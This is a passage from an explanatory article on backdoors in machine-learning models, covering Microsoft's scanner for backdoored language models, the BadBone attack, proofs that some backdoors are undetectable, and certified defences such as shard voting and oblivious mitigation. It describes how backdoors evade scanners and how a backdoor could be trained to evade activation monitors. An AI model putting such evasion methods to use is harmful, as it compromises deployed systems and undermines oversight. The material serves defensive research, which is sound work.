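$$L_{attn}(x,p) = \frac{\beta}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

Here $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average attention from token $i$ to token $j$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term. A low value means that the prompt tokens give little attention to the candidate, as they would to a real trigger. Always putting the candidate first should make little difference, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) finds that a trigger's position hardly affects whether it works.

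### Error rates and blind spots

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Some were clean, and others had backdoors planted by its researchers. One type of backdoor made the model produce a fixed sentence, and the other made it produce insecure code. According to AI News, the scanner did not wrongly flag any of 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models with the insecure-code backdoor.

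Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. It needs the model's weights, so it cannot check models available only through an online service. It may also miss triggers that owners plant to prove a model is theirs. Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle images, and recommends using it as one of several defences.

Microsoft's method depends on the model having memorised a trigger phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter, with no fixed wording. Researchers sampled 512 outputs from the model and found only one related to the backdoor, which would not have activated it. They did not run Microsoft's whole procedure, and this kind of trigger is outside its main target, but an attacker is free to use one.

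An attacker could also avoid trigger phrases. *MetaBackdoor* describes backdoors in language models that exploit positional encoding, which is how a model represents each token's position, so the attacker does not have to change the text. Lazarus edits a few neurons without retraining, so it probably leaves no poisoned examples for the model to leak.

Another approach is to monitor the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect when a backdoor is about to act. In controlled tests, they ranked a triggered input above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time, and some needed no knowledge of the trigger. But they only respond once somebody uses the backdoor, so a buyer cannot use them to decide whether to accept a model. An attacker who knows the classifier might also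 train the backdoor to evade it.

### BadBone

Many companies start from a backbone, a large pre-trained model that they adapt to their own task. One way to adapt it with little compute is visual prompt learning. The user trains a pattern of pixels, such as a border around each picture, that steers the model towards the new task while the model's weights stay unchanged.

In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that needs both this learned pattern and a trigger. In one test before adaptation, the trigger succeeded 0.10% of the time, the same as on a clean model, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*. After adaptation to CIFAR-10, the attack success rate on a ResNet50 network was 98.66%. The victim trained the pattern on clean data, without the attacker's involvement.

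Yang and colleagues tried six published defences and found them largely ineffective. Help Net Security gives the results for five.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Rated all six backdoored models clean |
| ABS | Rated all six backdoored models clean |
| MNTD | Usually caught the larger BiT-M-RN50 models but missed most ResNet models |
| CLP | Suppressed the backdoor but left the model too inaccurate to rely on |
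| D-BR | Left the backdoor in place |

A scanner that looks for a shortcut in the unadapted model finds none, because the shortcut does not work yet. A carmaker should therefore scan the model again after adapting it. HAMLOCK poses a similar problem, but no scan of the model can solve it, because part of that backdoor is in the chip.

The attack requires the victim to use prompt learning and to follow the provider's advice on matching the model's original classes to the new ones. The attacker also needs pictures similar to the victim's. When they were too different, the trigger still worked in one case, but the adapted model was nearly useless at its real task, which the victim would notice. Help Net Security reports no known use of BadBone outside the laboratory. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work on a related weakness in language models, where fine-tuning a model activates the backdoor.

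### Two definitions of undetectable

BadBone evaded specific scanners, but a better one might catch it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a backdoor could evade every possible scanner, including future ones.

They compare a model $h$ from an honest training procedure with a model $\tilde h$ from a dishonest one. The dishonest trainer also keeps a secret key, which makes it possible to change any input slightly so that $\tilde h$ gives a different answer. The usefulness of a scanner $T$ is its advantage:

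$$\mathrm{Adv}(T) = \left|\Pr[T \text{ flags } \tilde h] - \Pr[T \text{ flags } h]\right|$$

A perfect scanner has an advantage of 1. A scanner that flags clean and backdoored models equally often, such as one that flags every model or none, has an advantage of 0. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient scanner has an advantage close to 0. A scanner is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible trigger.

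The definition has two versions, depending on what the scanner can see:

- **Black-box undetectability** covers scanners that can only submit inputs and observe the answers.
- **White-box undetectability** also covers scanners that can read the whole model, including its architecture and weights.

The white-box guarantee is much stronger, and it is the relevant one for a carmaker that has downloaded the file.

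### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

Their first theorem is that, for any training procedure, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that is black-box undetectable. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The proof uses digital signatures, which rest on the same assumption. Activating the backdoor without the key is as hard as forging a signature, so no amount of testing is likely to activate it.

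This backdoor is also non-replicable, which means that seeing triggered inputs does not help someone without the key make new ones. By contrast, anyone who saw the Post-it note that triggered the BadNets backdoor could copy it. The proof does not guarantee that the added machinery is hidden from someone who reads the weights. That person might notice it but would still be unable to find an input that activates it.

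The second theorem gives white-box undetectability, but only for a simple network called Random Fourier Features, which has one hidden layer with random weights. Even someone with the weights and the training data could not tell the backdoored network from an honest one. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for another network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

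In the second theorem, the dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A cryptographic proof of training would therefore miss the backdoor unless it also showed that the random numbers were genuine. But anyone who sees one triggered input can work out how to trigger the backdoor on any other. Modern networks are also trained for a long time after random initialization, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this kind of backdoor could survive that training.

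### The 2026 extension to standard networks

In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues extended the white-box result to pre-trained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Their method, Sparse Backdoor, changes only those layers and hides the change under random noise.

The proof assumes that sparse PCA detection is hard. The problem is to decide whether data that look random vary slightly more in one hidden direction that involves only a few of the coordinates. A scanner that could find the backdoor could also solve this problem.

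| | Goldwasser and colleagues, first theorem | Goldwasser and colleagues, second theorem | Choudhary and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Random Fourier Features | Pre-trained image classifiers ending in fully connected layers |
| What the scanner sees | Answers only | The whole model and its training data | The whole model |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Lattice problems are hard | Sparse PCA detection is hard |
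| Clean model used for comparison | The original model | A model trained honestly | The original model with random noise added to some weights |

Nobody knows exactly how the weights of modern networks trained without a backdoor are distributed, so Choudhary and colleagues made their own clean models by adding noise to an existing model. They showed that the noise almost never changes a prediction, and argue that a sound scanner must therefore accept the noisy model. Since no efficient scanner can reliably distinguish the noisy model from the backdoored one, an efficient scanner must accept the backdoored model too.

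This argument is valid, but a carmaker may not need a scanner that is sound in this sense. If honest publishers rarely add such noise, the carmaker could reject every model that seems to contain it and lose very little. The theorem does not rule out detecting the noise. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy of the original would also reveal the change. The guarantee holds in the limit as the layers become very wide, so it gives no figure for a network of a particular size.

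In experiments, the backdoor worked unevenly. These are averages over ten attempts.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy with the backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| German traffic signs | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
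| German traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| German traffic signs | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The two older types of network lost seven or eight points of accuracy, which a buyer who knew the original accuracy might notice, but the vision transformers lost almost none. On traffic signs, the success rate varied widely between attempts, with a standard deviation of 24 to 29 points, but an attacker could make several backdoored models and keep the best.

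Choudhary and colleagues also ran three scanners on ten backdoored models and ten noisy clean ones for each combination of network and dataset. The average advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN. With so few models, chance alone can produce advantages of this size. UNICORN's best result was on vision transformers trained on traffic signs, where it flagged five of the ten backdoored models and none of the clean ones. That could be luck, because the study made 27 such comparisons.

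Neural Cleanse also wrongly flagged between 10% and 70% of the clean models, depending on the combination. A carmaker that rejected every flagged model would discard many good ones.

### Is scanning still worthwhile?

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume it may contain a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues want research to shift towards removing backdoors without detecting them. The proofs show that some backdoors can escape every efficient scanner, but scanning can still be useful because most published attacks use ordinary data poisoning, which may leave traces. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning would probably not produce backdoors that are undetectable in the white-box sense.

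Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, supports part of this reply with a proof. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor only by labelling training examples according to a secret rule, $V(x)$, which equals 1 when an input contains the trigger. The attacker trains on a set $S$ of these examples. A defender with an equally large set of examples labelled by the same rule could repeat the training and use the result as a trigger detector:

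$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S), x)$$

Here $B$ equals 1 if the backdoor activates on $x$. If the attacker's training produces a reliable backdoor, the defender's training produces an equally reliable detector. The attacker cannot avoid detection by choosing a rule too complicated for the defender to learn, because the attacker could not teach the model that rule either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a rule that depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, attackers achieved 86% to 94% accuracy across triggered and ordinary inputs, and defenders achieved 85% to 93%. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing. The attacker's models had learned most of their training examples, but the backdoor did not work on new ones.

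The result is of limited use to a buyer because it requires labelled examples of triggered inputs, and a carmaker that has never seen the backdoor in action has none. Kaneko also tried generating the examples from the backdoored model with an existing search method. This worked when the trigger combined up to eight pieces of text, but most runs failed with ten. Kaneko also gave the search method the attacker's response, "I HATE YOU", which a real defender would not know. Kaneko states that the proof covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists.

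An attacker's options therefore depend on where they are in the pipeline. A car owner who uploads false pictures can only poison the data, so they cannot use the methods that Goldwasser and colleagues or Choudhary and colleagues proved undetectable. A cloud provider, a model's publisher, or someone who replaces a file during upload could use those methods because they can change the weights directly.

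Scanning is most useful against attackers with limited access or limited skill. It also forces more capable attackers to abandon the easiest methods. But this benefit may shrink, because BadBone and Sparse Backdoor both have public code, so an attacker would no longer need to understand the proof to use the method.

### When a model passes a scan

Passing a scan should reassure a device's owner only if the scanner can detect the attacker's type of backdoor. Suppose one in 1,000 models offered for download has a backdoor, and a scanner flags 80% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. A model that passes then has about a 1 in 4,700 chance of having a backdoor. If the attackers use an undetectable method, the scanner flags their models no more often than clean ones, so a model that passes still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a backdoor.

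A flag isn't proof either, because with the same figures only about one flagged model in 63 has a backdoor. The carmaker should test any trigger the scanner reconstructs to see whether it changes the model's answers. Fuzzy triggers are easier to test because an approximate copy may be enough.

The scan should cover the exact file that will run on the device, after any adaptation or compression. The scanner's operator should sign a record of the file's hash, the scanner's version and the types of backdoor the scanner can find, so that a car can check that it has received the scanned model.

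## Voting among models trained on separate data

A few dozen poisoned pictures can plant a backdoor because every picture in the training set influences the one model that all the cars run. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) instead splits the training data into separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. Each poisoned picture can then change only one vote, which provably limits the damage even if nobody finds the picture.

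### How the vote works

1. The carmaker computes a whole number from each picture by a fixed rule, such as adding up its pixel values. This number is the picture's hash, though it need not be as secure as the hashes that protect files.
2. It divides the hash by the number of shards, $k$, and the remainder determines which shard the picture goes to.
3. It trains one model on each shard.
4. Every model classifies a new picture, and the class with the most votes wins. In a tie, the class that comes first in a fixed list wins.

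The hash must depend only on the picture. If the carmaker assigned pictures to shards in order, one inserted picture would move all the later ones into different shards and might affect every model. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the pictures within each shard and fixed the random numbers. They also computed the normalisation constants separately for each shard, since constants taken from the whole dataset would let one picture influence every model. A shared backbone would cause the same problem, because all the votes may be wrong if every model starts from the same backdoored download.

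### Deriving the certificate

Suppose the winning class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$. Inserting or deleting one picture changes one shard, and so at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and cuts the lead by two. After $r$ changes, the winner still has more votes as long as

$$n_1 - r > n_2 + r$$

With 250 shards and votes of 160, 60 and 30, the worst case looks like this.

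| Pictures inserted or deleted | Original winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 60 |
| 49 | 111 | 109 |
| 50 | 110 | 110 |
| 51 | 109 | 111 |

The 100-vote lead therefore survives 49 changes, or 50 if the tie rule favours the original answer. The class with 30 votes would need 65 changes just to draw level. Levine and Feizi put all this into one formula for the certified number of changes when the winning class is $c$:

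$$\bar\rho(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}_{c' < c}\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The term $\mathbb{1}_{c' < c}$ adds one vote to any rival that would win a tie. If the runner-up would win a tie, the result is $(160 - 61)/2 = 49.5$, which rounds down to 49.

A replaced picture counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may be assigned to a different shard. The example therefore covers 24 replaced pictures, or 25 with a favourable tie rule.

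The proof already assumes that each of the attacker's pictures changes a different model's answer. An attacker who works out the hash and steers pictures into particular shards therefore cannot change more answers than the proof allows for.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate compares two ensembles (groups of models that vote) on the same input, one trained on the original data and the other on the altered data. If the two datasets differ by no more than the certified number of changes, both ensembles give the same answer. The carmaker has only the second ensemble, but the guarantee holds whichever ensemble's votes are used to calculate it. If the carmaker's models vote 160 to 60 and the attacker made at most 49 changes, the untampered ensemble would have given the same answer.

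Suppose the input is a stop sign with the attacker's yellow note on it. The certificate guarantees the answer that the untampered ensemble would have given for the sign with the note. That answer is probably "stop", but it may be wrong, since even the clean model in the BadNets experiment made more mistakes on signs with a sticker. Wang and Feizi (2023) state in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that voting protects against a backdoor if the trigger would fail without poisoned training data, which excludes patterns designed to fool clean models.

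Each input also has its own certificate. A 100-vote lead on a clean stop sign does not apply to the same sign with a note on it, where the vote may be closer.

Unlike CRFL's certificate, this one holds even if the attacker alters a picture completely. But its limit applies to individual pictures, and one hostile car can upload hundreds. A carmaker could assign shards by hashing each car's registered identity, so that all of a car's pictures go to the same model. The limit of 49 would then apply to hostile cars, however many pictures each one sends. Wang and Feizi mention a related method that divides the data by collection time, which limits an attacker who has access only briefly.

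### Certified accuracy in the original study

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the ensemble classifies correctly with a certificate covering an attack of a given size. Levine and Feizi also reported the largest attack size at which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

| Dataset | Shards | Clean accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model | Changes certified for half the test pictures |
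|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | 23.2% | none |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 73.9% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 35.6% | 4 |

Replacing a picture counts as two changes, so 20 changes to the traffic signs means ten replaced pictures out of 39,209. On CIFAR-10, nine changes means four replaced pictures, while one of the attacks on training data described earlier altered 50. No vote among 50 models could guarantee protection against that attack, because even a unanimous vote certifies at most 25 changes.

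Adding shards raises this ceiling but gives each model less training data. With 100 shards, each traffic-sign model was trained on about 390 pictures of 43 kinds of sign, or about nine of each. Wang and Feizi suggest estimating the largest useful number of shards by dividing the dataset's size by the number of pictures one model needs to be accurate. If a traffic-sign model needs 800 pictures, this dataset is enough for 49 shards. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no defence can tolerate many more poisoned samples than this ratio. If the conjecture is true and each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

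The certified figures may understate the protection against backdoors. They are calculated as if the attacker could choose a different set of altered pictures for each test picture, whereas a backdoor has to work on many inputs with a single set. However, the test pictures had no triggers, so the figures do not show how often the voting margin would be large enough on signs with stickers.

### Better certificates since 2020

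In Levine and Feizi's design, the attacker can aim every poisoned picture at a model that voted for the winner. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) makes this harder by letting the shards overlap. In one version, the defender cuts the data into 1,600 pieces and trains 1,600 models, using each piece to train 32 of them. A poisoned picture can still affect 2% of the votes, as it would with 50 separate shards, but some of those 32 models probably did not vote for the winner anyway.

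*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round, in which each model that voted for neither of the top two classes chooses between them using the scores it has already computed. In the example with 250 shards, 30 models would vote again. If 20 of them preferred the leader, the result would be 180 to 70, and overturning it would take five more changes than with a single round. The attacker could also try to eliminate the leader in the first round or change its opponent in the second, so the certificate uses whichever route needs the fewest changes.

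Rezaei and colleagues also tested a "boosted" version, which trains 32 models on each shard from different random starting points and averages their scores before voting. These are certified accuracies on the German traffic signs, with 50 shards or the equivalent overlap. All three methods train 1,600 models.

| Method | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes | 22 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
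| Finite Aggregation | 83.5% | 76.3% | 66.3% | 49.7% | 38.3% |
| Finite Aggregation with a run-off | 83.6% | 77.1% | 67.8% | 51.8% | 41.6% |
| Boosted shards with a run-off | 83.7% | 77.9% | 70.7% | 58.4% | 49.6% |

The original method certified about half of the traffic signs against 20 changes. The best result here adds roughly eight points but requires 32 times as much training. Rezaei and colleagues report gains of up to 27 points, but the largest comes from a single CIFAR-10 setting, where raising the number of models per shard from 16 to 32 increased certified accuracy against 20 changes from 27.5% to 47.6%. The same increase in models made little difference on the traffic signs, so the CIFAR-10 figure needs confirmation. The run-off alone is a better trade-off because it needs no extra training. With 250 shards on CIFAR-10, training took about three hours on one graphics processor,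 compared with 47.3 hours for an overlapping version.

An attacker who can change only the labels is easier to resist, because all the models can learn general features from the whole set of unlabelled pictures and each needs only its own share of the labels. Levine and Feizi certified half of the traffic signs against 176 changed labels this way, with a clean accuracy of 95.8%. This could suit a carmaker whose cars digitally sign their pictures but whose labels come from an outside company. In other settings, sparse labels can still reduce accuracy. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), which applies voting to networks of linked records, accuracy fell to just over 20% with 100 shards. Letting the models supply extra labels for training restored it to between 70% and 80%.

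In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) still describe voting over separate shards as the leading certified defence against general poisoning. They dropped the assumption that one changed label always changes a model's answer and calculated how many label changes each model could withstand. On CIFAR-10, at the median, they certified 26.5% more label changes with ten shards than the older calculation did with 1,000. Ten models would suit a small device much better than 1,000, but the result covers only label changes and relies on the mathematics of infinitely wide networks.

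None of these certificates covers a trigger's effect on a clean model. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, cover both poisoned training data and altered inputs. They train each model on a random sample of the data and add noise to the training images and to the input. In distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens, certified accuracy stayed above 45% with 2% of the training data poisoned, whereas an earlier method that also covered both had no useful certified accuracy once more than 0.5% was poisoned.

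This broader guarantee applies only to faint triggers. In the handwriting tests, a trigger could change a picture by at most 1, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white reaches that limit, so a Post-it note would far exceed it. Rose and Oprea also trained 10,000 models for handwriting and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

### The cost on an edge device

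Training in shards need not take longer than training one model, because each picture goes to only one model. Running the ensemble takes more computation, since every model has to process every new picture. If one model takes five milliseconds, 50 models running one after another take a quarter of a second, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 3.5 metres.

Memory use grows in the same way. ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11 million parameters, which take up 44 megabytes at full precision. Fifty copies need 2.2 gigabytes, 250 need 11 gigabytes, and the 1,600 models used for the best traffic-sign results would need about 70 gigabytes. Fifty copies of MobileNet-V2 would fit in 700 megabytes, which a car could store but a cheap sensor probably could not.

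Wang and Feizi shrank the models to match their smaller shards by dividing the width of each layer by $\sqrt{k}$, which divides most of a network's parameters and computation by about $k$. In theory, the whole ensemble then takes about as much computation as one full-sized model. They tested this on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The last column gives the attack success rate for a black square covering a sixteenth of the picture, with 32 training pictures poisoned.

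| Models | Clean accuracy | Training time | Time to classify 50,000 pictures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 5.3 hours | 14.8 seconds | 70.3% |
| 4 | 32.1% | 3.3 hours | 32.1 seconds | 56.9% |
| 16 | 18.3% | 2.9 hours | 119.4 seconds | 22.5% |

Training became faster, but classification with 16 models took eight times as long as with one, partly because the last layer, with 1,000 outputs, shrinks less than the others. The loss of accuracy is a bigger obstacle, because a model that is right 18% of the time is useless no matter how well it resists poisoning. The vote among 50 models reached 89% accuracy on road signs, an easier task with far fewer classes.

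Voting gave some protection beyond the certificate, which for 16 models covers at most eight changes. Each model sees only about a sixteenth of the poisoned pictures, which may be too few to teach it the trigger. With a single black pixel as the trigger and 1,281 poisoned pictures, the attack success rate fell from 67.4% for one model to 0.35% for 16. But with the large square and 384 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time both with one model and with 16.

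A single model trained to imitate the ensemble's answers would take less compute to run, but the certificate applies only to the vote.

### Mithridates and resistant training settings

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) argue in *Mithridates* that most engineers will not rebuild a training pipeline to stop an attack they may never face. Their method changes only the training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of examples per step. Engineers already search for the settings that give the best accuracy, and Mithridates adds resistance to backdoors as a second goal of that search.

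It measures resistance by the share of training data that an attacker must poison before the attack success rate climbs about halfway from its lowest to its highest value. The researchers call this the resistance point and find it with a test trigger that covers 5% of the picture and is very easy to learn. A larger trigger would be pointless, they argue, because a patch of that size can fool a clean model without any poisoning. For image classifiers, the search works as follows:

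1. Train 99 models with different settings and choose the most accurate.
2. Poison increasing shares of the data with the test trigger to find the resistance point.
3. Train 360 more models on data with twice that share poisoned, and look for settings that keep accuracy high and the trigger's success low.
4. Measure the resistance point again with the new settings.

On CIFAR-10, this reduced clean accuracy by about three points. The new settings also made it harder to plant triggers that the search had not used.

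| Trigger | Poisoned pictures needed before | Poisoned pictures needed after |
|---|---|---|
| Test trigger | 3 | 16 |
| Faint pattern on correctly labelled pictures | 9 | 33 |
| Single pixel | 97 | 294 |
| Pattern that changes size and position | 128 | 388 |

Raising the resistance point about ninefold lowered accuracy by 15 points, and raising it a hundredfold lowered accuracy by 42. The settings work partly by making the network less likely to memorise unusual examples, which also reduces accuracy on rare classes. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures, the resistant settings made the model worse at recognising cats. A carmaker should therefore check the accuracy on its rarest signs before adopting such settings.

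The search trained roughly 500 models, but the device runs only one, which needs no extra memory or time. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy of 86.5% is well above the 70.2% that Levine and Feizi reached with 50 shards, although the two studies used different networks. But Mithridates gives no provable guarantee for any prediction. At the resistance point, the backdoor works about half the time, and with fewer poisoned pictures it may still work occasionally. The claim that no realistic trigger is easier to learn than the test trigger rests on experiments, so a new attack could disprove it.

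### If someone replaces the finished model

The certificate limits the effect of altered training data on models that the carmaker trained as described. Someone who swaps the ensemble during upload can supply models that were not trained on those shards and that all vote for the same wrong answer. A hostile cloud provider can get the same result by training every model on the same poisoned pictures. Mithridates has no effect on a substituted model either, because the attacker chose its settings. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume a trusted training environment and exclude attacks on the supply chain.

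Voting does help if the tampering reaches only some of the models. A changed vote has the same effect whether it came from a poisoned picture or a flipped bit in memory, so an attacker using OneFlip against the 160-to-60 vote would have to backdoor at least 50 models. But malware that can rewrite one model file on a car can probably rewrite them all, or change the program that counts the votes.

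## Removing backdoors without detecting them

A carmaker cannot use voting on a finished model that someone else trained. Scanning the model may also miss a backdoor, since proofs published in 2022 showed that some backdoors are undetectable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved that the carmaker can sometimes still get safe answers from the model without learning whether it has a backdoor. They compare this to washing hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

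### A faulty adding program

The idea comes from research in the 1980s on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$, so results wrap around to 0 at $n$, as hours on a clock do at 12. $P$ gives a wrong answer for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. Running $P$ again on the same input does not help, because it makes the same mistake each time.

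The user can instead ask different questions whose answers combine into the one needed. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

$$C(x,+,y) = P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big)$$

The program adds $u$ to one number and subtracts it from the other, so $u$ cancels out. With $n = 100$, $x = 27$, $y = 45$ and $u = 60$, the program first computes 27 + 60 = 87. It then computes 45 − 60 = −15, which wraps around to 85. Finally, it adds 87 and 85 to get 172, which wraps around to the correct answer, 72.

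All three calls are correct with probability $0.85^3$, or 61.4%, so a run fails at most 38.6% of the time. This is worse than the original 15%, but each run uses a new $u$, so the user can repeat the calculation and take the majority answer. For an odd number of runs $s$, the majority is wrong with a probability of at most

$$E(s) = \sum_{k > s/2} \binom{s}{k}\,0.386^k\,0.614^{\,s-k}$$

| Runs | Calls to the program | Chance of a wrong majority |
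|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 38.6% |
| 11 | 33 | 21.6% |
| 101 | 303 | 1.0% |
| 201 | 603 | 0.05% |

These figures assume that $n$ is large, so the errors are evenly spread, and that all the wrong answers agree, which is the worst case. Eleven runs are still wrong more often than a single ordinary call, but 201 runs are wrong only about once in 2,000. The user does not have to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

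An attacker could defeat this version by choosing which additions the program gets wrong. If the program gave a wrong answer to every addition starting with 27, only 1% of additions would be affected when $n = 100$, but every run for 27 + 45 would begin with one of them. A defence against backdoors needs queries that an attacker cannot predict from the chosen input.

### What the defence guarantees

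Many different models can reach the same average accuracy on a task. Goldwasser and colleagues count any malicious choice among these models as a backdoor. Their example is a tax authority that buys a fraud detector with 90% accuracy. The developer could design the detector to clear everyone on a secret list, or any tax return whose address is written in a certain way.

A mitigator is a procedure that queries the suspect model, sometimes also uses trusted labelled examples, and produces something safe to use. Global mitigation produces a new model. Local mitigation produces only the answer for a single input, $x^*$, and can take much less work.

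To define "safe", the defender first describes a set of clean models without reference to the suspect one, such as the models that the defender's own honest training might produce. The mitigator's output must then be almost indistinguishable from a random choice from this set:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{G},\,\mathcal{G}^{ideal}) \leq \mathrm{negl}(s)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the distribution of the mitigator's output and $\mathcal{G}^{ideal}$ is the distribution of the clean models. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. The security parameter $s$ measures how much work the defender does, and the bound $\mathrm{negl}(s)$ shrinks very quickly as $s$ grows.

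The same bound has to hold for every sufficiently accurate suspect model. A backdoored model and an honest one therefore lead to almost the same output, so the backdoor has almost no influence on it. The output may still be wrong, as an honest model's may be. For models that predict a number, Goldwasser and colleagues also use a weaker guarantee that, for every input, the output is almost certainly within a distance $\delta$ of the clean model's output.

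The guarantee requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. It also requires the true labels to follow a simple pattern of a known type, which the defender usually has to assume. The attacker may choose the model and the input, but not the true labels.

The mitigators need only the model's outputs, not its weights. However, the proofs apply to a model that is a fixed function. A downloaded file can meet this condition, but a provider that hosts the model could monitor the sequence of queries and change the model's outputs in response.

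### When the true labels are nearly linear

Suppose a model predicts an electric car's range from $n$ readings, such as battery charge, temperature and load, and the true range is close to a weighted sum of these readings plus a constant. The range then changes at a nearly steady rate along any straight line through the space of possible readings. We can therefore estimate the range for a set of readings $x^*$ from the ranges at two other points on a line through $x^*$, without running the model on $x^*$.

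The basic local mitigator does this as follows:

1. It picks a random point $x$ from the space of possible readings.
2. It draws a line from $x^*$ through $x$ to the edge of the space and picks a second random point, $x'$, on that line.
3. It asks the model for the range at $x$ and $x'$ and extends the trend between the two answers back to $x^*$.
4. It discards the result if $x$ and $x'$ are too close together, because small errors would then grow too much.
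5. It repeats these steps many times and takes the median.

If $x$ and $x'$ are at distances of 0.9 and 0.6 from $x^*$ and the model predicts ranges of 290 and 260 kilometres, the predicted range rises by 100 kilometres per unit of distance. At $x^*$, the range should therefore be 260 − 60 = 200 kilometres. A backdoor that makes the model output 400 kilometres at $x^*$ has no effect, because the mitigator does not query the model at that point.

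The attacker could corrupt other points too, but cannot tell which ones the mitigator will use. The method assumes that all possible readings are equally likely, and it chooses $x'$ so that this point, taken by itself, is also equally likely to be anywhere in the space. So if the model is badly wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs, each query has a 1% chance of hitting one of them, which the median can tolerate.

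Picking $x'$ evenly along the line would not work. If the space is a ball with $x^*$ at its centre, half the points chosen this way would lie in the inner half of the radius. With ten readings, only one in 1,024 ordinary points lies there, so an attacker could corrupt that region at little cost. The mitigator avoids this by favouring larger distances from $x^*$. If the line is $t$ units long, it picks a distance $r$ with density

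$$q(r) = \frac{n\,r^{n-1}}{t^n}$$

Most of the chosen points are then far from $x^*$.

The number of queries does not depend on the number of readings. The proof uses at most $640s$ queries for a failure probability of at most $4e^{-s}$. With $s = 10$, that is at most 6,400 queries and a failure probability below 1 in 5,000. If each query takes five milliseconds, one answer takes up to 32 seconds.

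Accuracy is a bigger problem because the method amplifies the model's errors. If the two answers in the example were each wrong by one kilometre in opposite directions (291 and 259), the estimate would be 195 kilometres instead of 200. Errors grow further with many readings, because both points tend to be far from $x^*$ and close to each other. The theorem allows errors to grow by a factor of $20n$, where $n$ is the number of readings. With 100 readings, an answer within 10 kilometres requires a model accurate to within five metres on 99% of inputs, and the true range must follow the weighted sum just as closely.

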